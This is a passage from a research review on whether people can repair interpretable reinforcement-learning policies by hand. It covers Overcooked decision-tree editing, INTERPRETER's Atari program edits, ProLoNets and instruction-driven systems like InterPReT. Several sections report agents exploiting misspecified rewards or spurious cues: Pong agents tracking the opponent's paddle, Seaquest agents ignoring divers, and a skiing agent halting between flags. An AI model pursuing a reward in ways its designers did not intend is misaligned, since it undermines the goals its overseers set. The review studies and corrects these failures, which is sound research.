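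The evidence for editing is weaker in the final round, where editing still beat the visible fixed tree but its advantages over the hidden tree and retraining were no longer significant. The final round is probably the fairer measure, because people were trying to maximize that score and because using the best of four scores favors people who change their teammate. Someone who edits the tree after every round tries up to four different teammates, and the best of those will tend to score higher than the best of four rounds with the same teammate, even if the edits are no better than random. This could account for part of the editors' advantage on best score.

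No group came close to the 408 points scored by two scripted cooks who shared ingredients. Even people with the network couldn't get far beyond the 306 points of the scripted cooks who worked separately. Paleja and colleagues call this a critical negative result for learned teammates. But both cooks in the 408-point pair followed the plan perfectly. A person playing with a perfect scripted partner would also lose some points through hesitation and mistakes, and the experiment didn't test that pairing.

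It is also unclear whether an editor could have built the scripted partner. If half of the ingredient-sharing strategy fits into 16 leaves and 13 features, the editors fell short because they didn't find it. Otherwise, the tree's limits prevented them from building it, and nobody had told them so.

### Editing against five minutes of retraining

Few experiments compare direct edits with retraining. In this one, editing led to a significantly higher best score in Optional Collaboration, but the final-round scores did not differ significantly. In Forced Coordination, neither measure showed a significant difference.

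In Optional Collaboration, the editors and the retraining group improved significantly from the first round to the fourth (p < 0.01 for each), and the other three groups did not. However, Paleja also compared the amount of improvement across all five groups and found no significant difference in either kitchen, so these results don't show that a changing teammate leads to more improvement than a fixed one.

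The retraining was also limited. The original tree took about 12 hours to train, while the three retraining sessions before the final round totaled 15 minutes, about 2% of that. The software had to model its human partner from recent play, and a round lasts only 200 steps. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that a five-minute session yields few training samples and that improvement wasn't guaranteed. They don't say how often the software rejected the new tree and went back to the old one. If it usually did, many people in the retraining group were effectively playing with a fixed tree.

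The editors had no time limit, but the software didn't test their edits in simulation. A bad edit stayed in the tree until the person noticed and undid it, whereas the retraining group was protected from updates that did worse in simulation. This difference favored retraining. It would be easy to give editors the same protection, because the software could play a few simulated games with the edited tree and show the result before the next round. The researchers suggest something similar for future versions.

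The five-minute limit is defensible because someone in the middle of a shared task won't wait 12 hours for a better teammate, and an edit takes effect at once. The comparison is a fair enough test of what can be done in a short break between rounds, but it gives little evidence about whether editing beats retraining when there is time to retrain properly.

### Seeing the tree without changing it

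People who saw the fixed tree scored no better than those who didn't, which isn't very surprising with trees this small. After a round or two with a teammate whose tree checks only one condition, a person has probably noticed most of what they would learn from reading the tree. A larger tree might contain more that people couldn't learn from watching, but it would also take longer to read.

Two earlier experiments in Paleja's thesis used somewhat larger trees, with four leaves, in the building game Minecraft. In the first, 48 people watched a person and a robot build a house together and answered questions about what the robot was doing and would do next. Seeing the robot's decision tree helped them predict its behavior (p < 0.05). In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot themselves. Less skilled players finished sooner when they were given a short phrase describing what the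 robot was doing, but not when they were given the full tree. Skilled players were slower with explanations than without them.

So a tree can improve people's predictions without improving their results. In Minecraft, people had to read the tree during the game, and Paleja suggests that this distracted the skilled players. That explanation doesn't apply to Overcooked, where people read the tree between rounds. The obvious problem there is that people who can't edit a teammate's tree can only work around the faults they find in it.

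### Who could use the editor?

In Optional Collaboration, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the final round. The paper gives p < 0.05 for the final-round effect, but its test statistic, F(1, 38) = 16.12, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003, so the evidence is stronger than the reported threshold suggests. Experience with video games made no significant difference.

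Paleja and colleagues infer from this that people with an engineering background get more out of interpretable models. That seems likely, but the analysis appears to pool all five groups, and people in two of them never saw a tree. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect more general experience, such as programming or working out how a system behaves. Testing whether familiarity with trees matters more for editors than for everyone else would settle this, but ten editors are too few for a reliable test.

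Usability ratings of the editor varied widely, with an average of 58.25 and a standard deviation of 27.61. Some people rated it above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor. This is consistent with the split in results among people who edited the tree in Forced Coordination, though the paper doesn't report whether those who liked the editor also scored well. Nearly all of these participants were young, educated and used to computers. The researchers have hospital and factory staff in mind for later work, and a similar tool for them would have to suit people with much less computer experience.

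### How people rated their teammates

After each kitchen, participants filled in standard questionnaires about the teammate. In Forced Coordination, the ratings didn't differ between groups. In Optional Collaboration, editors rated the collaboration as more fluent than people with retrained or hidden trees did (p < 0.01 for both) and saw the AI more positively (p < 0.05 for both). Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the network group. In the thesis, people also rated the fixed tree more positively when it was visible than when it was hidden (p < 0.05), so seeing the tree may improve opinions of a teammate without improving the score.

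Participants' own descriptions of the AI were much less favorable than their questionnaire answers. Paleja asked participants to describe the AI and sorted their words into positive, neutral and negative. In Forced Coordination, 41% of the editors' words were negative, compared with 17% or less in every other group. In Optional Collaboration, the share was 49% for editors, 69% for the retraining group, 39% for the visible-tree group and 19% for the network group. One possible reason the descriptions and questionnaires differ is that editors spent the breaks looking for faults in their teammate, so they had more to complain about when asked.

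Some of the appeal of editing may come from having control, whether or not the policy is readable. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) gave people control over a neural teammate in Overcooked without showing them a tree. They trained one network with extra rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. These rewards, which could be negative, changed at random between training games, and the network received their current values as part of its input. A person could then set each behavior to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage", and the network would adjust without further training. People found these partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could use the controls.

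This is a kind of reward change made in advance, and it avoids the problem of training a good tree. But it offers only 27 combinations of settings, all chosen by the designers. People can't use the three controls to express a rule such as "if I'm holding a tomato, bring a dish", but they can by editing a tree, provided that the features cover it.

### Repairing a policy or writing a new one?

Participants who edited the tree started with one or two tests and could expand it to 15. Anyone who added many tests was writing most of the policy themselves. The same thing happened with the TopOff program in the Karel study, and rewriting the policy would have been even easier in Overcooked because there was so little to replace.

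In Forced Coordination, the starting tree was a decent partner, and editing didn't help on average. In Optional Collaboration, the starting tree was poor, a simple script could score far more, and editing helped. These results fit the plausible explanation that people gain most where a sensible policy written from scratch would already beat the trained one, but two kitchens are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways.

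As in the Karel study, no group started from scratch. If people given an empty tree had done as well as the editors, the useful part of the system would have been the vocabulary of features and errands that the researchers designed by hand, not the 12 hours of training.

The weak starting trees also make the comparison with the network hard to interpret. In Optional Collaboration, editors began with a tree that scored 42% less than the network in simulation, but after three editing sessions their scores didn't differ significantly from the network group's. This result doesn't show how well they could have scored with a tree that started level with the network.

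Later work suggests that trees in this game don't have to start so far behind. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a tree for Overcooked as a series of if-else rules. One part of the tree predicts what the partner will do, and the other chooses an action to match. After each trial game, the model reads a record of what happened and rewrites a branch that caused trouble. The system keeps the new tree only if it scores at least as high as the old one.

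Zhang and colleagues tested their trees with AI partners in five standard kitchens, playing each of the two cooks in turn. The trees scored higher than a fictitious co-play network in all ten cases. In one kitchen, where the cooks have separate areas on either side of a counter, the tree averaged 275 points as the first cook and the network averaged 141. These scores aren't comparable with those from the 2024 experiment, which used different kitchens, rewards and partners, and the language model did the editing, not people. But trees like these would give human editors a competent policy to start from, with enough rules that repairing one would be a different task from writing a new one.

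## What has been shown by researchers editing the policies themselves?

Researchers have repaired readable policies by changing as little as one line or one word. In the best-known examples, Kohler and colleagues edited programs for three Atari games and got the behavior they wanted each time. These edits prove that a short repair exists, which isn't obvious in advance because a policy could spread one mistake over dozens of tests. They don't show that anyone other than the researchers would find the repair, and in at least one of the three games the researchers already knew what was wrong.

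### From a network to a short Python program

The programs come from INTERPRETER, which distills a trained network into if-else statements. It works with the positions of objects such as paddles, sharks and divers, which a separate tool reads from the game's memory, so nobody has to deal with pixels. It has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to play the game. For the Atari games this took 20 million steps.
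2. Drop every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong, which only move up and down.
3. For each pair of remaining features, add their difference as a new feature.
4. Fit ten trees in turn with DAgger or VIPER's weighted version of it, collecting 10,000 game steps for each, and keep the tree that plays best.
5. Write the tree as Python code and merge branches that lead to the same action.

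Letting a tree test the difference between two features matters a great deal. A tree that tests one feature at a time can check whether the ball is above some fixed height, but not whether it is above the paddle, so it needs many tests just to follow the ball. On the Atari games, no such tree came close to the network's score, however many nodes it had. But including differences creates a huge number of candidate tests. Seaquest has 172 features, which make 14,706 pairs. Dropping the constant features leaves 54, or 1,431 pairs. Unless the constant features were dropped, INTERPRETER ran out of memory on the games with the most objects.

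INTERPRETER has no way to distinguish comparisons that make sense from those that don't. Its Pong program uses `Player.y - Ball.y`, which a person would have chosen too. But its Seaquest program also subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height, a test that probably no one could edit with confidence.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong fault in a different kind of readable agent, the SCoBot, which they built for *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them such as distances and speeds, and then picks an action with a decision tree distilled from a small network. When the researchers followed one decision through the tree, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely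 ignored the ball. They then measured a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been more reliable to follow.

To confirm the fault, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based networks both dropped to the level of random play. Another test, LazyEnemy, makes the opponent stand still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it, which should, if anything, make it easier to beat. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari*, a set of modified Atari games, that networks that averaged 16.0 points in ordinary Pong averaged −12.6 against the lazy opponent, on a scale from −21 to 21.

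Delfosse and colleagues fixed their SCoBots by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. Training for 20 million frames took 5 hours and 42 minutes. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent. They could also play when the opponent was invisible.

Kohler and colleagues fixed the same fault by hand. This is their Pong program, slightly tidied, with vertical positions counted from the top of the screen:

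```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:                     UP
    else if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81:     DOWN
    else:                                   do nothing
else if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:                     DOWN
    else:                                   UP
else if Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43
        and Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20:        UP
else:                                       do nothing
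```

Only one of the six conditions uses the opponent's height, and the program reaches it only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that condition. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its performance no longer collapsed against the lazy opponent. They could leave the threshold at 0.25, probably because the positions are normalized and the two heights are nearly always the same.

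This is a bug fix in the usual sense. The goal stayed the same, and the researchers checked both the ordinary game score and the case that used to fail. This edit is the best supported of their three.

The one-word edit appears much quicker than nearly six hours of training partly because the SCoBots work had already done the hard part, which was discovering that the agent watched the wrong paddle. Quentin Delfosse is a joint first author of both papers, so the INTERPRETER team knew exactly what to look for. The edit was also easy because the program was short. If a longer program used the opponent in 30 places, someone would have to find and replace all of them, and some of the replacements might need new thresholds. Removing the opponent from the inputs works no matter how many tests use it.

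A quick option between the two, which neither team reports trying, may be to delete the opponent from the features and fit the program again to the same flawed network. In ordinary Pong, the ball's height predicts the network's actions almost as well as the height of the opponent's paddle does, so the new program would probably follow the ball. INTERPRETER takes only a few minutes to fit a program once the network exists, and nobody would have to train a new network or search through code.

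### Rescuing divers in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers who need to get to the surface. The game's manual tells players to retrieve as many divers as they can. According to Kohler and colleagues, however, the reward comes from killing enemies, not from saving divers, so neither the network nor the program distilled from it brought the divers up. The researchers added one line at the top of the 32-node program:

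```
if diver_0.x > 0:     return "UP"
```

The condition presumably becomes true once a diver is on board, and the submarine then heads for the surface regardless of what else is happening. It saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

Kohler and colleagues present this as correcting a misaligned policy, but in the terms used here it is a goal change, because the original program did well by the reward it was trained on and the researchers wanted something that reward left out. A goal change often lowers the original reward, but their discussion of the edit gives no ordinary game score. There are two reasons to expect a drop. The new line overrides everything below it, including any test that would have steered the submarine away from a shark. It also makes the submarine rise without shooting, whereas 11 of the 13 actions in the original listing fire a torpedo. A lower score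 could well be acceptable for the sake of rescuing divers, but readers can't judge that without knowing how much lower it is.

The measure is also lenient, because a submarine that saves one diver and then sinks counts the same as one that saves twenty, although the goal stated in the manual is to save as many as possible.

In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues tried to reach the same goal by changing the reward. They asked a language model to write a reward function for rescuing divers and trained new networks, which did learn from it. The two papers don't measure results the same way, so it is unclear which approach rescues more divers.

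The one-line edit works because the surface is always straight up. Kangaroo has a similar mismatch between the reward and the manual. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey, but agents earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. A one-line edit would almost certainly fail there, because the right direction alternates from floor to floor and the kangaroo also has to climb between floors. A person could write rules for all that, but it would amount to writing a new policy. The SCoBots researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey and retrained the agents, which then completed the level.

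### Two programs for Tennis

In Tennis, Kohler and colleagues edited the policy to improve its play, rather than to fix a bug or change its goal. INTERPRETER's programs with 16 to 64 nodes couldn't match the network in this game, where the player is sometimes above the net on the screen and sometimes below it. The researchers extracted a separate 32-node program for each side, and each program played well only on its own side. They joined the two with a single hand-written test, `player.y - enemy.y > 0`, which selects the program to call. The combination outperformed both a single 32-node program and a single 64-node program.

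The researchers made this decomposition to improve play in the ordinary game, and they measured play in that game, so it avoids the problem with Seaquest. It isn't strictly a direct edit, though, because only the joining test is hand-written. The two programs below it came from further distillation, so a person with only the original 64-node program and a text editor couldn't have made this change.

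The joining test compares two features, so INTERPRETER could have chosen it without a person's help. It probably didn't because its tree-fitting algorithm is greedy. The algorithm picks whichever test most improves the fit immediately, and splitting the court in two might improve it very little until each half has its own rules. A person who knows tennis can see that the split will help later. Finding such splits may be a more promising role for human editors than looking for bad thresholds, but a single example is weak evidence for that.

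### The survey of 19 practitioners

The INTERPRETER paper also includes a user study, in which nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated its programs higher than those of three other methods. The paper's summary describes the programs as more "adjustable", but the study did not test editing, since no participant adjusted anything.

Participants filled in an online form that showed four policies for Pong: a set of polynomial equations, a very long list of rules from SCoBots, a short list of weighted logic rules from a method called NUDGE, and the Python program above. They rated each policy from 0 to 10 for how well they could see which features mattered, how well they could follow its decisions, and how much they trusted it. The fourth rating, called "adjustment level", was for "your ability to easily correct the programs, in case of suboptimal behavior", and the bottom of its scale was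 labeled "I cannot change anything". The form included no faulty behavior to correct and no place to write a correction.

The survey also told participants, "You do not have to carefully read them". That is reasonable for a quick survey, but it means the ratings mostly reflect how approachable each policy looks. Eighteen lines of Python will look easier to change than two pages of rules full of decimals, and they may be easier to change, but the survey can't establish that. Participants also had to give their names, which may have made their ratings more generous if they knew who had developed each method.

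The form showed all 19 participants the unedited Python program, which had only six conditions and still contained `Enemy.y`, a documented fault. To measure trust, the researchers asked whether participants could check that the policy chose the right action for the right reasons, and this program got the highest rating of the four. The other three policies also used the opponent's position, so the ranking isn't a mistake. But if the researchers had also asked whether anything in the program looked wrong, they would have had a small study of fault-finding.

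Because user studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues (2025) replaced human raters with two measurements: how long a policy takes to compute an action and how many bytes its code takes up. Both are reasonable stand-ins for how hard a policy is to read, but neither involves anyone trying to change it.

### An algorithm that checks every edit

In Ringer and Tokic's work, an algorithm makes the edits. It starts with a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves and tries to shrink it without lowering the return. They compare three ways of pruning. The one that works best in most of their tasks runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, and runs the policy again. If the return is still high enough, the algorithm keeps the cut. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes the policy needs.

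The return after a cut is high enough if it is at most a fixed amount below the previous version's return and no lower than a fixed floor. Suppose the original tree earns 100, the allowed drop is 5 and the floor is 80. After a version that earns 90, the next must earn at least 85. After a version that earns 83, the next must earn at least 80, because of the floor. If a version earns 110, the next needs only 95, which is 5 below the original tree's return, so a lucky run doesn't make every later cut look like a failure.

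Ringer and Tokic call the process auditable because it records every accepted edit and the return that followed. Most hand edits, including those in the Overcooked study, are documented less fully. But the recorded returns are noisy. In one lunar-landing task, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then recovered to 206 with 32 leaves. The standard deviations were between about 90 and 165, so some of these changes could be due to chance. A single entry is therefore weak evidence that a particular cut was harmless.

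The check also uses the original reward. It would have worked for the Pong repair if someone had added games against the lazy opponent, but it might well have rejected the Seaquest line if that line lowered the game score.

All of these edits are deletions, and no people took part. Ringer and Tokic count leaves as a measure of readability and say that user studies are needed to test whether smaller trees are easier to understand.

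### Would someone else have found the repair?

When researchers edit their own policies, they have already made most of the difficult decisions. They have chosen the game, they know its fault or its missing goal, and they understand the features because they built the system. They can also choose which edits to publish. Kohler and colleagues describe three successful changes but don't say how many others they tried or how long any of them took. The SCoBots paper reports one failed first attempt. In a skiing game, the researchers rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it was meant to pass between, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. That was a change to the reward rather than a hand edit to the policy, but there's no reason to think that hand edits always work the first time.

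*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) shows that the result of editing a neural robot policy can depend heavily on who makes the edit. The researchers worked on a simulated robot arm that was told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, but usually dropped the cube too early. They diagnosed the problem as a misread instruction and developed a change to the network's weights to correct it. They then gave seven AI editors, all copies of the language model Claude Opus, one failing task each and no help. Three editors submitted an edit and four left the policy as it was. Only one edit, for the cube and banana task, passed a test on new starting positions. On the same 64 starts of that task, the unedited policy succeeded 5 times, the AI editor's version 30 times, and the version developed with the researchers' diagnosis 55 times.

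These editors were AI systems, and each submitted edit changed between about 1,000 and 4,000 unreadable weights, so the results don't show how well people would edit a short program. The study's design does carry over to research with people. Abbas and Seraj withheld the diagnosis from the editors and scored the results on starts the editors had never seen. The second precaution was important. On a task where the arm has to pick up eyeglasses, one edit raised successes from 12 to 18 out of 32 during practice, but its gain on new starts was too small to rule out chance. When the researchers ran an unchanged policy twice, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped.

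A blind test with people would be fairly easy to set up for Atari programs, because researchers already have a large stock of faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 224 variations across 33 games, most of them meant to be no harder than the original. About 130 people recruited online practiced an original game and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 of 15 games, while those of the neural agents mostly fell. SCoBots did better than the networks but still lost about 20% overall, so readable policies have plenty of these faults too. The lazy opponent is also one of the built-in Pong modifications in *JAXtari* (2026), a newer suite of Atari-style games. Researchers could give participants a program that wins the original game and loses the variation, let them watch it fail,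 and count how many repair it within half an hour.

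## Can people state the rules and let training fill in the details?

People can often describe how an agent should behave even if they couldn't choose the exact thresholds or find a faulty line in its program. In a 2021 study, 15 people built small decision trees for drones that track wildfires. Nearly all the trees performed better than a random one before training, and training improved most of them. Later studies used language models to turn people's instructions into policies and also found benefits, but it is harder to tell how much the people contributed.

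Stating rules differs from editing a policy. Writing a policy means starting with nothing, while editing one means changing a part and leaving the rest alone. Restructuring means changing which features and rules a policy uses and then letting software work out the numbers again, so parts that nobody mentioned can change too. Raising the delivery robot's battery threshold by hand was an edit. It would be restructuring if the robot's owner asked for more caution about the battery and the software chose the test and the threshold.

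### Building a tree from menus

*Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2021) introduced ProLoNets, differentiable decision trees that start from a person's rules instead of random values. Suppose someone wants the cart in cart pole to move left when it is right of center, and right otherwise. The software turns this rule into one soft test, with a weight of 1 on the cart's position, 0 on the other three features, and a threshold of 0. One leaf gets the action "left" and the other "right".

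The agent follows this rule only loosely at first. With the steepness α at its starting value of 1, a cart at position 2 moves left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. At position 0.1, the probability is only about 0.52. Some looseness is useful because the agent has to try other actions to learn whether they work better.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the weights, thresholds and leaves. The tree can also grow. The agent keeps a second copy in which a random test and two new leaves replace each leaf, and trains both copies. When a new pair of leaves becomes clearly more decisive than the old leaf, the pair and its test replace that leaf in the original tree. A trained ProLoNet can contain tests that nobody wrote, and a test that began with one feature can end up combining all the features.

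In the wildfire study, two drones had to stay above two moving fires on a 500-by-500 grid. Each drone's inputs were how far north and west each fire was and whether that drone was the closer one to the fire. Each drone could move north, south, east or west. The reward was the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so a perfect score was zero.

The participants were between 21 and 29, and most studied computer science. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they watched a visualization, talked through a strategy, and then built a tree by picking actions and checks, such as "If Fire 1 is to my west", from menus. The researchers trained the trees after the participants had finished, so they never saw how training changed their rules and couldn't revise them.

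A preprint of the paper, *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019), prints some of the participants' descriptions. Before seeing the menus, one person suggested flying in some direction and checking whether the distance to the fire shrank. The tree can't do this because its input is only the current state, with no earlier distance to compare. The descriptions from people who had used the menus are much more alike. Usually, the first step is to check whether the drone is closest to the first fire, and the next is to go through the compass directions one by one. In one description, the drone flies east when the fire is to the west. If that person's tree contained the same mistake, training had to correct it.

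The table gives median rewards, with interquartile ranges in brackets. The baseline is the strongest alternative, a ProLoNet with random starting values.

| Starting point | First 50 episodes | Last 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' trees | −23 (19) | −7.9 (29) |
| Random values | −87 (26) | −52 (7.9) |

The participants' trees were significantly better than the baseline both at the start of training (p < 0.001) and at the end (p = 0.011), and they improved significantly in between (p < 0.01). A typical participant's tree did better at the start (−23) than the random baseline did at the end (−52). The paper's abstract reports improvements over the baseline of more than 80% before training and more than 60% after it, but the improvements calculated from the medians are about 74% and 85%.

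The test statistics also imply that only one tree can have started out worse than the baseline and that at most two got worse during training. But some trees still performed poorly after training. The reward can't exceed zero, so an interquartile range of 29 means that about a quarter of the agents finished at −29 or lower, below where the median tree began.

Two of the other alternatives also used the best of the participants' trees. LOKI trained a network to imitate the tree before switching to reinforcement learning, and DJINN used the tree to lay out a network's connections but not to set its rules. Both did worse than a ProLoNet that started with the rules themselves. This is good evidence that people can write a useful first policy when the designers have already supplied suitable checks. Many of the participants studied computer science, though, so the result doesn't extend to what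 the paper calls "average users".

### Starting from a description in English

Menus become tedious for larger trees, so *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that translates an English description into a tree. Reinforcement learning then starts from that tree, as in a ProLoNet.

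To train the translator, the researchers collected 400 pairs of trees and descriptions from crowd workers, half for a taxi task and half for highway driving. The workers saw pictures of the task and filled in a tree with 15 slots by dragging checks and actions into place. They then described the tree in words. The researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match their trees and added automatic paraphrases, which brought the total to almost 1,000 examples per task.

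The translator reproduced the whole tree exactly in 86% of taxi cases and 80% of highway cases. In one failure, it replaced a plain instruction to drive to the city with a longer branch that checked the waiting time in the village first. Both accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Tambwekar and colleagues split the data into training and test sets after adding the paraphrases and don't mention keeping versions of the same description in the same set.

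There is also little evidence that the descriptions led to better trained policies. In the taxi task, the best return during training was 8.79 for trees from descriptions and 8.26 for random trees. On the highway, the returns were 10.00 and 9.81, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.4. The figures for descriptions are averages over the best 5 of 10 to 15 trees, and the paper mentions no similar selection for the random trees.

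A bigger limitation is that nobody in this study specified a policy only in words. Every worker had already built the tree by hand, and someone describing a finished tree will naturally follow its structure. The researchers acknowledge this and say they assumed, without testing, that people would rather write a description than build a tree. People's preferences may not be a good guide anyway. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues found in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022) that readers preferred text but predicted a policy's actions better from a tree.

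### Teaching a racing car with instructions and demonstrations

In ProLoNets and the translation system, people state their rules once. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, let people keep changing them. Their system learns to drive a simulated racing car, and one round of teaching works like this:

1. The person types an instruction, such as "Slow down in front of a bend".
2. A language model reads all of the person's instructions so far, plus a worked example from lunar lander. It picks the relevant features, plans how they should affect the steering, gas and brake, and writes a small program with adjustable weights and a first guess at each weight.
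3. The person drives the car with a gamepad, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the program's actions match the person's as closely as possible.
4. The system displays a summary of its strategy in English and drives the car from any starting point the person chooses. The person can then add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

One generated program begins with this rule for steering:

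steering = 0.30 × offset − 0.40 × direction − 0.20 × heading

Here the offset and direction are averages over the stretch of track ahead, and the heading is the car's. Training can change the three numbers, but it can't add a feature that the language model left out.

InterPReT is a clear case of restructuring because the language model writes each new program from the list of instructions, without receiving the previous program. A new instruction about bends could therefore change how the car behaves on a straight, even if the person was happy with that part.

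InterPReT uses imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. It has no reward, and training only makes the car drive more like its teacher. If someone types "go fast" and then demonstrates slow driving, the system treats the slow driving as fast. It also can't follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues compared two groups of 17 people. One group used InterPReT, and the other gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could give as many demonstrations and test the car as often as they liked, and they decided when to stop. A fast car could earn them a bonus of up to $5. Participants were between 18 and 44, and 29 of the 34 had little or no experience of developing AI. The researchers had already removed one person whose car was slower than one that only steered left.

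They measured average speed, which is the number of track tiles covered divided by the time taken, with a limit of 40 seconds. On the track that people had used for teaching, the groups scored about the same, 51.5 with InterPReT and 49.6 without (p = 0.64). InterPReT did better under less familiar conditions:

| Test | InterPReT's advantage | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
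| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 | 0.034 |
| Difficult starting positions, same track | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 | 0.040 |
| Random errors in the controls, same track | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 | 0.042 |

An advantage of 8 is worthwhile when a typical car scores about 50 on its own track, but the intervals are wide, so the true effect could be quite small. The pattern is still plausible, because a network can copy more of the accidental details of someone's driving on one track than a program with a few sensible features can.

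People using InterPReT also needed less driving data, about 5,500 time steps instead of 9,700 (p = 0.02). At 25 steps per second, that saved them nearly three minutes of driving. Their whole sessions averaged 36 minutes, compared with 28 for the others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Writing and revising instructions may have used up the time they saved on driving.

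Both groups rated usability at about 27.8 on the questionnaire's scale. InterPReT users had higher expectations for their cars on the familiar track than the other group had for theirs (p = 0.04), although the cars were about equally fast there. On new tracks, where InterPReT had an advantage, the groups' expectations didn't differ significantly.

### Correcting soccer tactics by talking

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to editing, because it gives the language model the existing program and prompts it to make local changes. People still never edit the code themselves. The researchers asked 20 competitive soccer players to each teach the system one of three tactics, such as luring a defender away from a teammate.

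Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and demonstrated the tactic twice while explaining it aloud. A language model that also handles images turned the recordings into a program. The player then saw the program as a flow diagram and watched an avatar that carried it out and narrated its reasons. Players could comment once on the diagram and once on the avatar's play, but most commented only once in total. The language model filled in the details when it wrote the program, and there was no training by reward or by adjusting weights.

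Kim and colleagues measured correctness and completeness before and after the feedback. For correctness, players watched the avatar and scored it against a checklist. For completeness, they sketched the flow diagram they had wanted, and the researchers calculated what percentage of its boxes and arrows also appeared in the system's diagram. Extra boxes don't reduce the completeness score, which is a weakness because some players complained that the diagrams were cluttered with redundant ones.

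The first programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. After feedback, completeness rose by 16.68% on average (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by 6.87%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.10). So the diagrams moved closer to what players wanted, but it is much less clear that the avatar played better. The completeness result covers only 12 of the 20 players, and the one exclusion the paper explains doesn't account for all eight missing players. The standard deviation of the completeness gain was 36.54%, more than twice the average, so some programs probably got worse. The study also had no control group in which the language model revised programs without feedback.

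Seven players saw no improvement on either measure. In four of these cases, the program deadlocked, waiting for a condition that never became true. In the paper's example program, the avatar receives the ball and then waits for a clear path to either the teammate or the goal. If a defender blocks both, it waits forever, and the player would see only an avatar standing still. The system had announced its plan but didn't report which condition was unmet, so players couldn't tell what to correct. Elsewhere the paper counts deadlocks in only 2 of 20 evaluations and doesn't explain the difference.

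This problem seems fixable, since a display could show which conditions are currently true. Two of the other failures are more worrying for anyone who wants to edit by talking. To save time, the researchers left the original demonstration videos out of some repair requests, and the language model deleted branches that the players had wanted to keep. When one player ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", the model cut the program short. People make plenty of mistakes in a text editor too, but it doesn't interpret a casual remark as an instruction to change the program.

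Even so, 18 of the 20 players agreed that correcting the system was easy. Those 18 must include some of the seven whose programs didn't improve.

### Who supplied the improvement?

None of these studies asked people to find a fault in an existing policy and repair it by hand. A policy's improvement could come from the person's rule, the language model's own knowledge, or the training, and only the contribution of the person's rule is relevant to direct editing.

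The ProLoNet study best separates what people contributed from what training added, because it used no language model and measured the trees at the start of training. By that measure, people supplied most of the improvement over a random tree. Silva and Gombolay's other experiments, with rules that one of the authors wrote, show that this depends on the task. In a small StarCraft II combat task, an agent starting from these rules averaged 8,900 reward points, while a random start averaged −1,300. The agent with the rules still averaged 8,800 when it couldn't grow new tests, so the rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In lunar lander, the agent with the rules averaged 86 with growth but only 49 without it, slightly below the 55 of a random start.

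InterPReT's results are harder to attribute to any one feature because the group using it had instructions, a language model and a structured program, and the other group had none of these. Participants' instructions averaged 55 tokens, perhaps 40 words, so the language model had to supply a lot of the detail. For example, someone who types that the car should stay in the middle of the road hasn't said how far to turn the wheel.

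Zhu and colleagues tested part of this by using the InterPReT group's demonstrations to train a program that the language model had written without human instructions. It did significantly worse under every condition, which suggests that people's instructions matter. But the comparison somewhat favors InterPReT, because its users had chosen their demonstrations while watching their own programs drive, and each change to the instructions gave them another program to try. A fairer control would let the language model write as many programs without instructions and keep the best one.

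The language model's starting weights matter too. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a thesis that includes the InterPReT study, reports an earlier experiment that used detailed rules from researchers instead of laypeople. The program landed successfully in 89% of lunar lander trials when training began from the language model's weights, and in 70% when it began from random weights with the same structure. Code that a researcher wrote from the same description did about as well as the language model's.

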